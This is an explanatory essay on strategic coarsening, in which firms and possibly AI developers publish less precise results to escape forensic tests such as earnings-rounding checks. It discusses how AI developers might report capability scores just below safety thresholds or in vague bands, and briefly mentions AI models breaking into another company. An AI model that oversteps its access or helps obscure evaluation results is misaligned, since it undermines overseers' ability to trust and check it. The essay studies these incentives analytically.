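# Strategic coarsening: how firms, and possibly AI developers, report less detail when forensic tests examine their numbers

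## What is strategic coarsening, and why would scrutiny cause it?

Strategic coarsening means publishing results in less detail because the detail would expose the publisher to detection or criticism. The incentive arises when an organisation measures something about itself, publishes the number, and has a stake in how it looks, which is common in accounting and economics. Outsiders cannot see the underlying records, but they can collect many published numbers and look for patterns that honest measurement would be unlikely to produce. A forensic test is a statistical check of published numbers for such traces of manipulation or selection.

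A rounding test checks whether unrounded figures, such as a company's earnings per share, fall just above the rounding point more often than expected by chance. A bunching test compares the number of results just on the favourable side of a threshold with the number just on the other side. Both tests need fairly exact figures. An organisation that fears them can stop manipulating its figures, or it can publish figures on which the tests no longer work.

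Companies that develop large AI models are in a similar position, because they test their own models for dangerous abilities and publish the results themselves. It is easy to show that they have an incentive to coarsen those results, but much harder to determine whether any of them has done so.

### How developers grade their own models

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help with serious harm, such as building biological weapons or attacking computer networks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the question as what a model can enable an actor, or in some cases the model itself, to accomplish. Many of these evaluations are scored exams. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), for example, lists a set of 100 "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking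 exercises at high-school, collegiate and professional level. Others, such as trials of how much better people perform a task with AI help, give evidence that is harder to reduce to one number.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer describes in advance and ties to a duty. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recounts that the company built its policy on "if-then" commitments to apply stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three fields (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI describes these levels in words, so it also sets "indicative thresholds", which are test scores chosen in advance as signs that a model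 may have reached a level. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs these scores with all the other evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject.

The public learns the outcome from a system card, a developer's report on a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI uses that name, while Google calls it a "model card" (*Blueprints of Trust*, 2025). In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found little consistency in the details developers give about their evaluations, and proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. OpenAI promises in its framework to publish the scope of its testing and its evaluations for each field, but reserves the right to redact or summarise them where necessary, for example to protect safety or intellectual property.

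The developer writes the threshold, runs the test, judges the result and drafts the public account of it. It can also revise the threshold. Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research and development in April 2026 and described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the substance. Crossing a threshold can also be expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August amid early signs that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, described "great cost and delays" to the company's research. It put the overhead of new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Some of this was due to a separate event, a break-in by OpenAI's own models at the AI company Hugging Face, so the figures overstate the expense of the threshold alone.

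A developer in this position has a reason to prefer a result just below the threshold, and it does not need to falsify anything to get one. Scores depend on how hard the tester tries to draw an ability out of the model, with better tools or more attempts, so OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound. A tester who stops at 49% can report that score truthfully, even though more effort might have raised it.

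Sources differ on whether AI developers behave this way. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a position paper, holds that they design evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. It argues from incentives and does not measure how evaluators behave. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, goes further in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, claiming that commitments consistently give way when they conflict with shipping a model. In at least one prominent counterexample, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. This shows that OpenAI does not always place its models below the threshold, but Astra may not have been a close call, and the temptation to do so arises in close calls.

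### One score, four reports

Suppose a developer gives its new model a biology test of 100 questions. The model answers 49 correctly, and a score of 50% triggers costly safeguards. (This is cleaner than real practice, where a body like the Safety Advisory Group would look at much more than one score.) The developer could report the result in any of these ways:

| What the developer publishes | Kind of report | Scores that the reader cannot tell apart |
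|---|---|---|
| "49%" | Exact figure | None |
| "45 to 50%" | Band | 45, 46, 47, 48 and 49 |
| "Below threshold" | Qualitative verdict | All fifty scores from 0 to 49 |
| Nothing | Silence | All 101 scores, if the developer would have kept silent whatever the result |

A band is a range reported instead of an exact figure. The band in the table runs from 45 up to, but not including, 50. If it included 50, the reader could not tell whether the model had reached the threshold. A qualitative verdict is a conclusion stated in words, without the figure it is based on.

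The exact definition of coarsening compares whole reporting rules, not single messages. A reporting rule assigns a message to every possible result. Rule *g* is coarser than rule *f* if any two results that share a message under *f* also share one under *g*, and *g* gives the same message to at least one pair of results that *f* separates. Anyone who has the message from *f* can therefore work out the message from *g*, but not always the other way round. From "49%" a reader can work out the band, and from the band the verdict. Some pairs of rules cannot be ranked. A band of "40 to 60%" leaves open whether the model reached 50%, which the verdict settles, while the verdict leaves open whether the score was 12% or 49%.

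Economists use the same structure. *Persuasion by Dimension Reduction* (2021) defines an information design as a map from possible states of the world to a "dictionary" of messages. *Coarse Information Design* (2023) covers the case closest to a band, where the sender divides a range into subintervals and reveals only which one contains the true value. The subintervals can differ in width, so a developer could in principle publish narrow bands for low scores and one wide band around the threshold. This would look detailed but hide which side of the threshold a score in the wide band fell on.

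In both of these models, the sender commits to a rule before seeing the result. AI developers usually make no such commitment about precision, so the model in *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2018) may fit them better. In that model, the sender sees the result first and then discloses any interval that contains it. The sender wants to appear to have a high value, so the best strategy is to report an interval from the true value to the top of the scale. A developer that wants a low score and gets 49% would instead report "at most 49%". If the developer always used its true score as the upper limit, a reader who knew this could infer the exact score, and the report would not be coarse at all. A reader who took the range at face value would guess its middle, about 25%. How much a vague sentence in a system card hides therefore depends on how the reader interprets it.

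Deversi and colleagues also give some everyday cases. A college that ranks tenth is likely to call itself a "top 10 college". Researchers often write that a result is significant at the 5 percent level when the p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect) is just under 0.05, but print the exact value when it is far lower. The second habit is more worrying for forensic testing, because it leaves out the exact values just under 0.05, which are the ones a test would be used to examine.

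### What coarsening is not

Misreporting means publishing a false figure, such as 49% for a model that scored 52%. If the model did score 49%, reporting "45 to 50%" or "below threshold" is coarsening, because both are true but less precise. Coarsening is safer for the developer than publishing a false figure, which may invite litigation, as Deversi and colleagues point out.

Withholding means publishing no report. Mathematically, silence is the coarsest message, and Deversi and colleagues write it that way for convenience but treat it as a different act. It helps to distinguish withholding from coarsening because they can have different causes. *Strategic Withholding and Imprecision in Asset Measurement*, by Bertomeu, Cheynel and Cianciaruso, models a manager who can withhold bad news by claiming to have no information. In the model, the best strategy makes the worst reported news coarse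 if and only if the firm faces a penalty for not disclosing or a cost of disclosing. If something similar holds for AI developers, a developer that can stay silent without penalty has little use for a vague verdict, and coarsening becomes attractive once it has to publish something.

Obscure writing leaves the detail in the report but makes it hard to find. A developer might put the 49% in an unlabelled chart on page 112, or give only the number of wrong answers in each of nine sub-tests. In a laboratory experiment by Jin and colleagues, described by Deversi and colleagues, senders had to disclose their number but could present it as the sum of a long string of other numbers. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* treats complexity as something that company managers can vary separately from the breadth and precision of what they disclose. The difference between complexity and imprecision matters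 for a forensic test because a researcher can add up the string and run the test, but can't recover 49% from "below threshold".

Leaving out whole evaluations is a less obvious form of coarsening. Suppose the developer ran three tests, on which the model scored 49%, 30% and 62%, and the system card contains only the first two scores. Both published scores are exact, but the full result is the set of three, and the card would read the same if the third had been 5% or 95%. Withholding that score therefore coarsens the set. The same happens when a developer tests a model with and without its safeguards and publishes only the safeguarded score, a practice that McCaslin and colleagues list among the known problems of selective disclosure. Not running the third test is different, because then even the developer does not have the score.

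### From scrutiny to less detail

The causal claim has three steps: a forensic test relies on some detail in published results, the reporter learns of the test, and the reporter removes that detail because of the test. Each step needs its own kind of evidence, and it is easy to find support for one and assume the other two.

The first step is technical, and researchers can check it without knowing anyone's motives. They run the test on exact figures, convert the figures to bands or verdicts, and run it again. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) is probably the nearest thing so far to a forensic test of AI results. It audits whether published leads on AI leaderboards could have arisen from hidden selection among models, using public data as detailed as the results on individual test items. A bunching test would also need many scores. On a 100-question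 test, a result near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so a single 49% could easily be due to chance.

The second step requires evidence that the reporter knew about the scrutiny before changing its reporting, such as a reply to the researchers, an internal memo or advice from a consultant. A publication date only shows when the reporter could have known, but it can rule out some explanations. The leaderboard audit appeared in September 2026, so gaps in system cards from 2025 cannot be a response to it.

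The third step is the hardest. A fall in detail after the forensic test became known is some evidence, but other things change over time too. The evidence would be stronger if detail fell among reporters whom the test could embarrass but not among comparable reporters whom it could not, or if it fell only in the figures that the test uses. If the developer in the example switched to "below threshold" where its models score in the high forties, but kept reporting exact figures where they score 12%, that would be suspicious. If it switched to verdicts everywhere, innocent explanations, such as security or the limits of the measuring instrument, would be more plausible.

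Less detail does not by itself show strategic coarsening. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three system cards from spring 2025, all of which reported some version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its score but left out the human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Because each developer left out something that another reported, it is hard to infer a motive from the omissions.

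When Deversi and colleagues let people in a laboratory choose between precise and vague messages, many chose vague messages that made them look better, much as the theory predicts. This makes it more plausible that people coarsen when it benefits them. But the senders wanted to raise another player's guess, and nobody was checking their messages for manipulation, so we can't infer from the experiment whether a forensic test makes people coarsen more.

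Even proof that a developer coarsened its reports strategically would not show that it had manipulated results. An honest developer whose models happened to score 47%, 48% and 49% on three tests would have good reason to worry about a bunching test, and might prefer to publish "below threshold" three times. The leaderboard audit similarly limits its findings to public claims, "not private conduct".

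## What happened after researchers tested company earnings for rounding?

Researchers have tested company earnings for rounding for more than twenty years, and the US stock-market regulator has since reportedly used the same idea to choose companies to investigate. This makes earnings a natural place to look for companies coarsening their accounts to escape a forensic test. But no study appears to show that companies cut detail in response, and some companies may have had easier ways to evade the test.

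### How the test works

Earnings per share are a company's net income divided by the average number of its common shares over the period. As Jordan, Clark and Waldron (2021) explain in *Testing for Earnings Management in the U.S. Amid the COVID-19 Pandemic*, US accounting rules require companies to report the result in dollars and cents, so 13.4 cents becomes 13 and 13.5 becomes 14.

A tiny change in income can therefore move the reported figure by a whole cent. Bloomberg Opinion's *Better to Round Up Than Down* (2018) describes a company with one million shares and quarterly income of $1,014,900, which reports $1.01 a share. With another $200 it would report $1.02, and it might get the $200 by delaying a purchase of printer toner until the next quarter. Most listed companies need more than that. In 2013, the median company needed an extra $44,000 to raise its quarterly earnings per share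 by a tenth of a cent.

Outsiders can usually calculate a company's unrounded earnings per share, in cents, by dividing net income by the share count, both of which are in the company's accounts. Advisor Perspectives' *Quadrophobia* (2010) describes two researchers doing this with Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts. The relevant digit is the first one after the decimal point, which shows tenths of a cent. If companies account honestly, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear there about 10% of the time. If managers keep turning 13.4 cents into 13.5, there will be too few fours.

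A cruder version of the test counts only how often the figure rounds up. Digits 5 to 9 round up and 0 to 4 round down, so the split should be about even. Neither version works on a single result, because an honest company is as likely to earn 13.5 cents as 13.4, so both need a long run of quarters or a large group of companies.

Companies that lose money have the opposite rounding incentive. A loss of 13.5 cents rounds to 14, so managers would rather have a loss of 13.4 cents, which rounds to 13. The *Online Appendix for “Quadrophobia”* reports that in loss-making quarters, the digits 1 to 4 each appeared in the tenths place more than 10% of the time, and the digits 5 to 9 each appeared less than 10% of the time. A fault in the database or the arithmetic probably would not produce a pattern that reverses when profits turn into losses.

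### What the studies found

In 2003, Das and Zhang reported that profitable companies had a tenths digit between 5 and 9 more often than expected by chance. Other researchers doubted this kind of evidence because sample selection, or dividing earnings by another number, can also produce odd patterns in earnings. *The shapes of scaled earnings histograms are not due to scaling* (2014) addressed both doubts by comparing two versions of earnings per share for the same company and year. One followed the accounting rules of the time, and the company published the other later to fit a new standard. Managers could hardly have aimed at a standard that did not yet apply. The results still pointed to managers steering earnings per share, and neither sampling nor division could plausibly explain them.

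Miller, Martin and Bahnson used the cruder test in a 2012 article, which two of them summarised in Accounting Today's *The Spirit of Accounting*. They recalculated nearly 330,000 positive quarterly results from about 8,200 public companies between 1995 and 2009, and found that 53% rounded up. If half should have rounded down, 6% of that half rounded up instead. The share rose to 9% where earnings were 20 cents a share or less, and to 20% where they were a single cent. An extra cent matters far more to a company that earns one cent a share than to one that earns a dollar.

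Miller and colleagues then looked for the individual companies responsible. A company that rounds up in 23 of 40 quarters may just be lucky, since an honest company would round up at least that often 21.5% of the time. For 28 of 40 quarters, the probability is below 1%. The researchers set their limit at 0.1%. About eight of the 8,200 companies should fall below that limit by chance, but 320 did. One company had rounded up in all 42 of its quarters. The column gives the odds of that as one in 10 quadrillion, which seems to be a mistake, since 42 fair coin tosses all come up heads about once in 4.4 trillion tries.

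Miller and Bahnson write that these managers lied, but the statistics can't show that. Accounting leaves room for judgement about when to record income and expenses, and a company can make those judgements in the same direction every quarter without breaking a rule. In *Quadrophobia*, Grundfest and Malenko (2009) write that the missing fours may result from proper accounting but are still associated with other problems.

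The best-known version of the test came from Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, and Nadya Malenko, then a doctoral student. Grundfest was a former commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which later took an interest in his work. They called the shortage of fours "quadrophobia". According to The Stanford Daily, they began with filings from 22,460 companies between 1980 and 2006. The insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer reports that a 2014 version extended this to 951,612 quarterly reports from 25,189 companies up to 2013. In that version, fours appeared 8.5% of the time, according to *Quarterly EPS Guidance Targeted, and Quadrophobia Allegedly Investigated*, a client note from the law firm Davis Polk. The share was 7.9% among companies that analysts followed. Twos and threes were also too rare, but other financial measures did not show the anomaly.

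Yao Shen joined as a third author for the final version, *Quadrophobia* (2022), printed in 2023. The three found fewer fours at companies where executives' pay depended more on the share price, and at companies that expected to break the terms of their loans. Fours were especially rare when rounding up let a company meet analysts' forecasts. Investors did not seem to detect the practice.

The appendix also covers how companies add the extra tenth of a cent. Das and Zhang had guessed that managers would adjust short-term items because they have little time between calculating earnings and announcing them. Malenko and colleagues measured these items as the change in current assets other than cash, minus the change in current liabilities other than debt, divided by the company's total assets a quarter earlier. Fours were rarer when this measure was high. They found no such link with cuts to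 research spending, discounts to raise sales, or other changes to the business itself, which are hard to arrange in the last few days.

### How much a missing four reveals about one company

Malenko and colleagues gave each company a score, Q(N), which is 1 if the company had no four in its last N profitable quarters and 0 otherwise. The probability that an honest company has no four in N quarters is 0.9 to the power N, which is 66% for four quarters, 35% for ten and 1.5% for forty. About a third of honest companies would therefore score 1 over ten quarters, so that score is weak evidence about any particular company.

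The score does carry some information, because companies that avoid fours tend to keep avoiding them. In one check, which left out the last quarter of each financial year, companies that had reported no fours in ten earlier quarters reported one 7.9% of the time in the next quarter, against 9.0% for the rest. When the check used forty earlier quarters, the gap was wider, at 7.0% against 8.7%.

The score also predicts trouble, though the effect is smaller than a phrase like "predicts enforcement" might suggest. The simplest models in the appendix imply that a score of 1 over ten quarters has these effects:

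| Later event, for violations alleged to begin within five years | Chance with at least one four | Chance with no four |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting enforcement by the regulator | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Class-action lawsuit | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Restatement of accounts | 15.9% | 16.4% |

These differences are statistically significant because the models use hundreds of thousands of company-quarters. The link with enforcement also holds after the researchers control for many standard warning signs. But the link between the ten-quarter score and restatements loses significance when they also control for inventory turnover, which makes the sample smaller. The score is therefore a reasonable way to decide which of several thousand companies to look at first, but a poor basis for accusing any of them.

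### How the regulator took up the idea

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial reporting, seems to have used it for that kind of sorting. In June 2018, news outlets reported that its enforcement staff had asked at least ten companies about accounting adjustments that could have pushed up their earnings per share. Fox Business' *SEC probes whether companies rounded up earnings* cites unnamed sources who said that the study was widely read inside the SEC and that the agency's economists had repeated parts of it with similar results. The SEC had not confirmed any of this when the law firm Cleary Gottlieb sent its clients *Potential SEC Inquiry* (2018). Malenko told reporters that "the rounding itself might not be fraud" but that it signalled an aggressive approach to accounting.

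In September 2020, the SEC (2020) announced the first cases under its EPS Initiative, which were settlements with two companies. Interface, a carpet maker, had made unsupported manual accounting adjustments in several quarters of 2015 and 2016, often when its internal forecasts were below analysts' estimates. Some of these adjustments changed the amount set aside for managers' bonuses. Interface paid $5 million, and two former executives paid a total of $115,000.

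Fulton Financial marked down the value of its mortgage servicing rights in quarters when it was already on course to meet or beat forecasts. The markdown conflicted with the method described in its filings. Reversing it in mid-2017 added a cent to earnings per share in a quarter when Fulton would otherwise have fallen short. Fulton paid $1.5 million.

In August 2021, Healthcare Services Group, which cleans hospitals and other care facilities, became the third company to settle, paying $6 million. According to Strategic Finance, a magazine for management accountants, the company was late in recording the cost of settling lawsuits, which let it report earnings that met forecasts to the penny or came close. None of the three companies admitted or denied the findings.

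The SEC charged none of them with rounding. Turning 13.5 cents into 14 is correct arithmetic, and the violations were in the accounting entries and disclosures behind the earnings. The SEC's announcement attributed the cases only to "risk-based data analytics" and did not mention fours. The link to fours comes from a Wall Street Journal report. According to CFO Dive's 2021 summary of it, the SEC compares a company's latest quarterly report with about a dozen years of earlier ones and looks for too few fours. Latham & Watkins' *SEC Announces First "EPS Initiative" Enforcement Actions* points out that Interface and Fulton had both met or slightly beaten forecasts for several quarters in a row before a sharp drop, and suggests that this pattern may have drawn the SEC's attention.

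If the press account is right, published detail matters mainly when the SEC screens companies. A company whose accounts no longer reveal the digit might stay off the SEC's list, but publishing less detail doesn't protect it once the agency asks for internal records.

### What companies did next

Company finance departments had probably heard of the test by the summer of 2018. The financial press had covered it in 2010, and by that summer law firms were sending their clients notes about it. The consultancy AlixPartners later described the study, and Strategic Finance urged boards and auditors to look harder at unusual accounting entries but did not discuss the units in which companies report. This coverage shows that companies could have responded to the test, but it provides little evidence about whether they did.

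Jordan and colleagues say companies had mostly stopped rounding up well before quadrophobia had a name. They cite earlier research, including *Earnings Management To Report an Additional Cent of EPS* (2015), to argue that the practice largely disappeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set stiff penalties for fraudulent reporting. They then tested whether it came back during the pandemic. Among 877 companies earning between one and 99 cents a share in financial years ending from April 2020 to March 2021, 49.94% had a digit that rounded down, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance.

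With 877 results, the margin of error is about plus or minus 3.3 percentage points, so the data would fit a true rounding-up rate of 53%, the rate Miller and colleagues found across all their companies. The test could have detected a return to large-scale rounding, but it might have missed a return to the 1995 to 2009 average. If the practice did fade after 2002, the most likely cause is the new law. That decline would be, at most, an example of companies manipulating less, and it has no bearing on whether they published less.

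*Quadrophobia* does not establish whether companies changed their behaviour once they knew about the test. No table in its appendix compares the frequency of fours before and after 2009, or before and after 2018. The evidence linking the score to later enforcement covers quarters up to 2011, to restatements up to 2015, and to lawsuits up to mid-2007. Much of it comes from a time when few managers had reason to think about the tenths digit, so the score may work less well now that they do.

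There appears to be no study showing that companies reported less precisely because of rounding tests, or tracking whether they switched from reporting in thousands of dollars to millions after the tests became known. The idea that companies coarsened their accounts to escape the tests is therefore a guess. It may still have happened, and because the question is narrow, a relevant result could be in a paper about something else. Quarterly reports are public, so a researcher could record the unit used in each one and check whether companies with unusually few fours switched to millions more often after 2009 or 2018 than similar companies with a normal number.

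### Why a switch to millions would work

The guess is at least arithmetically plausible. US companies must report earnings per share to the cent, but the test also needs an income figure, which they can report in less detail. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and reports income of $13,440 thousand. Earnings per share are then 13.44 cents, so the first digit after the decimal point, which the test examines, is 4. If the company instead reports income of $13 million, a reader knows only that income is between $12.5 million and $13.5 million. Earnings per share are then between 12.5 and 13.5 cents, and the digit could be any of the ten. The published figure of 13 cents doesn't help, because it covers the same range.

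In general, if a company rounds income to the nearest *r* dollars and has *S* shares, the width of the range in cents is

*w* = 100 × *r* / *S*.

The digit changes every tenth of a cent, so the test needs *w* to be well below 0.1. When it is, the range crosses from one digit to the next in a share of cases equal to about *w* / 0.1. For the company in the example, reporting in thousands gives a width of 0.001 cents, and only about 1% of its results would be ambiguous. The effect of the switch depends heavily on the number of shares:

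| Shares | Width in cents if income is in thousands | Width in cents if income is in millions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.01 | 10 |
| 100 million | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 10 billion | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

A company with 10 billion shares can still be tested if it reports in millions, though about one result in ten will be ambiguous. Very large companies therefore hide little from the test by reporting in millions, but switching to millions matters for companies with fewer than about a billion shares.

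Rounding the share count also makes the result less precise, though to a smaller degree. If the company in the example reports its income in thousands but rounds its shares to the nearest million, as "100 million", earnings per share lie between about 13.37 and 13.51 cents, so the digit could be 3, 4 or 5.

Sometimes a reader can use the reported cents to recover part of the detail that the switch removes. Suppose the company has 80 million shares instead, so its true figure is 16.8 cents and it reports 17. Earnings of "$13 million" imply a range of about 15.6 to 16.9 cents a share. Only figures of 16.5 or more round to 17, so the true figure must lie between 16.5 and about 16.9. The reader can't recover the exact digit but knows that the figure was rounded up, which is enough for the cruder test. A careful tester could still use some results like this, though far fewer than before the switch.

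Companies would also still benefit from rounding up after the switch. A company with 100 million shares needs $60,000 of extra income to raise its earnings from 13.44 to 13.50 cents a share. Its accounts would then show income of $14 million and earnings of 14 cents a share, the same figures as a company that honestly earned 14.2 cents a share.

Rounding has blocked the test in one real case, although the companies did not do the rounding. Malenko and colleagues conclude that managers mainly target "pro forma" earnings, which leave out items that the company presents as one-offs. They could not examine the digits of those earnings directly because the IBES database stores them rounded to the cent. They inferred the behaviour from ordinary earnings instead. In those figures, fours were more common in quarters when one-off charges made the two kinds of earnings differ.

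A company worried about its missing fours might leave its units alone and manufacture some fours instead. Knowledge Problem's *How to Fake Sincerity in Reporting Quarterly Results* pointed out that companies could do this once the test was public. Moving from 13.2 cents to 13.4 leaves the reported figure at 13, so investors would see no difference. A single four resets the ten-quarter score to 0 and keeps it there for the next ten profitable quarters. The cruder test would still show the company's excess of rounded-up quarters, because 13.4 rounds down just as 13.2 does. The blog also noted that a sudden run of fours after a decade without any would look odd.

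Faking a four is easier to hide than a change of units, which anyone can see at the top of the accounts. But it requires another accounting entry made to produce the desired number, and entries of that kind got Interface into trouble. Reporting in millions requires no such entry, so a company that fears investigation more than awkward questions might still prefer it.

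## Do organisations give less detail when they are watched more closely?

Rounding tests may never have led a company to report less detail in its accounts, but researchers have studied the broader question of whether managers become vaguer when outsiders who profit from bad news gain more power over the company. The best-designed evidence comes from a US experiment involving short sellers, who bet that a share price will fall. One study of the experiment found that managers became vaguer, but only about bad news. Other studies found more disclosure, and later work casts doubt on most of the conclusions drawn from the experiment.

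### Different watchers want different things

Much of this research concerns earnings forecasts, in which managers tell investors what profit they expect. They can give a single figure, a range, a minimum or maximum, or only words. *Short Selling Pressure, Stock Price Behavior, and Management Forecast Precision* (Li and Zhang, 2014) reviews earlier studies of this choice, and their results are mixed. Baginski and Hassell (1997) found more precise forecasts at companies that more analysts follow. Ajinkya and colleagues (2005) found the same at companies with more institutional ownership and more outside directors. But Karamanou and Vafeas (2005) found less precise forecasts at companies with more effective boards and audit committees, as did Bamber and Cheon (1998) at companies more exposed to lawsuits.

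A plausible explanation is that analysts and large investors want detail and can turn to other companies if they don't get it, while a lawyer suing the company can use a precise forecast that turned out wrong. The findings are only correlations, though. Analysts may prefer to follow companies that already publish precise forecasts. To measure the effect of scrutiny, researchers need cases where some companies came under scrutiny and others didn't, for reasons unrelated to the companies.

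### An experiment with short sellers

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. From 1938, US rules made short selling slightly harder while a price was falling. In an example from *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* (Black, Desai and colleagues, 2024), the last trade was at $28.05 and the best bid was $28.00, so a short seller could not sell at $28.00 and had to wait for a buyer at $28.05. The Nasdaq exchange had a similar but weaker rule.

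In July 2004 the SEC announced that it would suspend these rules for a third of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares. It ranked the companies on each exchange by trading volume and picked every third one, which is close to a random draw. It published the names of the 986 companies it chose. The suspension was part of Regulation SHO and ran from May 2005 to July 2007. The SEC then abolished the restrictions for everyone.

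The chosen companies are usually called pilot firms, and the rest are called control firms. The SEC did not choose pilot firms for their reporting habits, so if only pilot firms changed how they reported, that would be hard to explain except by the experiment or chance.

### Vaguer about bad news

Li and Zhang compared quarterly earnings forecasts in the eight quarters before May 2005 with those in the eight quarters that followed. They had 3,130 forecasts from 346 pilot firms and 6,175 from 711 control firms. They used only single figures and ranges, which made up about 93% of the quarterly forecasts in their database. For a range from *L* to *U*, at a company whose share price was *P* at the start of the quarter, they defined

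*precision* = −(*U* − *L*) / *P*.

Suppose a share costs $20 and the company forecasts earnings of 14 to 18 cents a share. The range is 4 cents wide, or 0.2% of the share price, so its precision is −0.2%. A single-figure forecast has no width, so its precision is zero, the highest possible. Li and Zhang sorted forecasts into good and bad news by comparing the middle of each one with the median forecast of analysts. If the analysts' median was 20 cents, the company's forecast is bad news, because its middle is 16 cents.

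They then subtracted the change in precision at control firms from the change at pilot firms. This "difference in differences" removes the effect of anything that made all companies vaguer at the same time. For bad news, pilot firms' precision fell by about 17% of its average level relative to the control group. This estimate adjusts for forecasts issued together with an earnings announcement, when investors get two pieces of news at once. The fall was also statistically significant without that adjustment.

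The effect is small in absolute terms. Li and Zhang estimate that the ranges widened by 0.031 units, which implies an average width of about 0.18 units. If the unit is a percentage of the share price, as it must be for the ranges to be plausible, the average range on a $20 share was about 3.6 cents wide and the experiment widened it by about 0.6 cents.

Managers did not significantly change their ranges for good news, which is the main reason to suspect that they were trying to hold up the share price. That motive would give them a reason to widen only the bad-news ranges. If easier short selling had just made profits harder to predict, they should have widened the good-news ranges too.

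The textbook rule for combining two uncertain estimates, which weights each by its reliability, shows why. Suppose investors expect 20 cents and the company then issues a forecast centred on 16. If investors give the forecast as much weight as their earlier belief, they now expect 18 cents. If a wider range persuades them to give the forecast only half as much weight, they expect about 18.7 cents, so vagueness has kept expectations 0.7 cents higher. With a forecast centred on 24 cents, the same vagueness would leave expectations 0.7 cents lower. (All this assumes that investors take a wide range as honest uncertainty and not as a sign of something worse.)

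Li and Zhang found a significant effect for bad news but not for good news. They estimated the two effects separately, though, and this difference in significance does not establish that the effects themselves differ. A real effect on good-news forecasts would also have been harder to detect because there were fewer of them. When forecasts were sorted the traditional way, good news made up 30% of the pilot firms' forecasts and bad news 57%.

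Li and Zhang also found that pilot firms were no more likely than control firms to stop issuing bad-news forecasts. The size of the news they announced and the bias and accuracy of their forecasts did not change significantly. If the result is right, these managers coarsened bad news without withholding or misreporting it. Li and Zhang reason that silence and false figures risk lawsuits and lost reputation, while managers can largely choose how wide a range to give.

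Among companies less profitable than was typical for their industry, pilot firms' annual reports also became 3.2% harder to read on an index based on word and sentence length, and the files grew by 13.3%, both relative to control firms. This is obscure writing rather than coarsening. Li and Zhang call this part of their study explorative.

### Was it the short sellers?

Some of the supporting evidence suggests that managers had share prices in mind. After the rules changed, share prices at pilot firms reacted more strongly to bad-news forecasts, but not to good-news ones. This stronger reaction came in the same two years as the vaguer forecasts, so if managers were blurring bad news to soften the reaction, they only partly succeeded. Forecasts lost more precision at firms where the chief financial officer's wealth depended more on the share price, and also at smaller firms and those followed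 by fewer analysts.

Li and Zhang repeated the comparison using a made-up start date of May 2002, three years before the real one, and found no effect. This makes it less likely that pilot firms were already moving towards vaguer forecasts for some unrelated reason.

The loss of precision came mostly in the second year of the experiment, although the SEC had published the list of pilot firms in July 2004. Li and Zhang suggest that firms learned from each other, since pilot firms became vaguer in the second year if others in their industry had done so in the first. That is possible, but the delay also left more time for other causes to affect what firms reported.

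The SEC abolished the rules for everyone in July 2007, so control firms' bad-news forecasts should have become as vague as pilot firms'. They did become less precise, but by much less than the pilot firms' had, and pilot firms remained vaguer. The financial crisis was starting by then, so it's hard to tell how much this counts against the result.

If short sellers did cause managers to be vaguer, the vagueness was strategic but not necessarily selfish. Li and Zhang point out that a manager might defend the share price for the sake of investors, for example to keep the confidence of customers and lenders.

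### The same experiment, with more disclosure

Clinch, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Short Selling and Firms’ Disclosure of Bad News*, studied the same experiment and expected managers to become more forthcoming. (These are a different Li and Zhang.) They argue that short sellers find bad news and trade on it, so a manager gains less by withholding it. They also argue that once the price has started to fall, the manager will find it harder to claim in court that the company knew nothing.

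The results matched that prediction. Pilot firms became about 5% more likely to issue bad-news forecasts, and issued them about two days earlier. They also announced bad quarterly earnings earlier, but only by about a fifth of a day. The effects were statistically significant only at firms that had issued more than three forecasts before the experiment.

This partly contradicts the 2014 study, which found no change in how often pilot firms issued bad-news forecasts. The claims about precision and frequency could still both be true. A manager who feels forced to disclose might give only vague information, and Bertomeu and colleagues' model predicts something similar when silence is penalised.

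More frequent forecasts would also make the 17% harder to interpret. The extra forecasts might come from quarters when managers were unsure of the outcome and would previously have kept quiet. Those forecasts would naturally have wide ranges, so average precision would fall even if no manager had deliberately blurred anything. Li and Zhang got the same result after removing the companies whose forecasting habits had changed. This is some reassurance, but it depends on how well they could identify those companies.

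Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Short Sellers and Long-Run Management Forecasts*, found a third response. Pilot firms issued more long-run forecasts of good news but did not change how often they forecast long-run bad news. The researchers think managers were trying to discourage short sellers. Their study covers longer horizons than the quarterly forecasts above, so it does not contradict the other two findings. But a manager who fears short sellers might blur bad news, release it sooner or advertise good news, so that fear could explain almost any change in disclosure after the fact.

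Evidence from outside the experiment also points towards more disclosure. In November 2008 Japan began to require traders to report any short position larger than 0.25% of a company's shares, and the exchange published the reports. In *Short selling threats and management disclosure behavior*, Moriwaki and Shuto (2024) looked at companies that resembled the short sellers' targets and so had reason to think they might be targeted next. These companies revised their forecasts more often than companies under less threat, but only the overpriced ones issued more downward revisions. Moriwaki and Shuto infer that managers were correcting the price before short sellers could profit from the overpricing.

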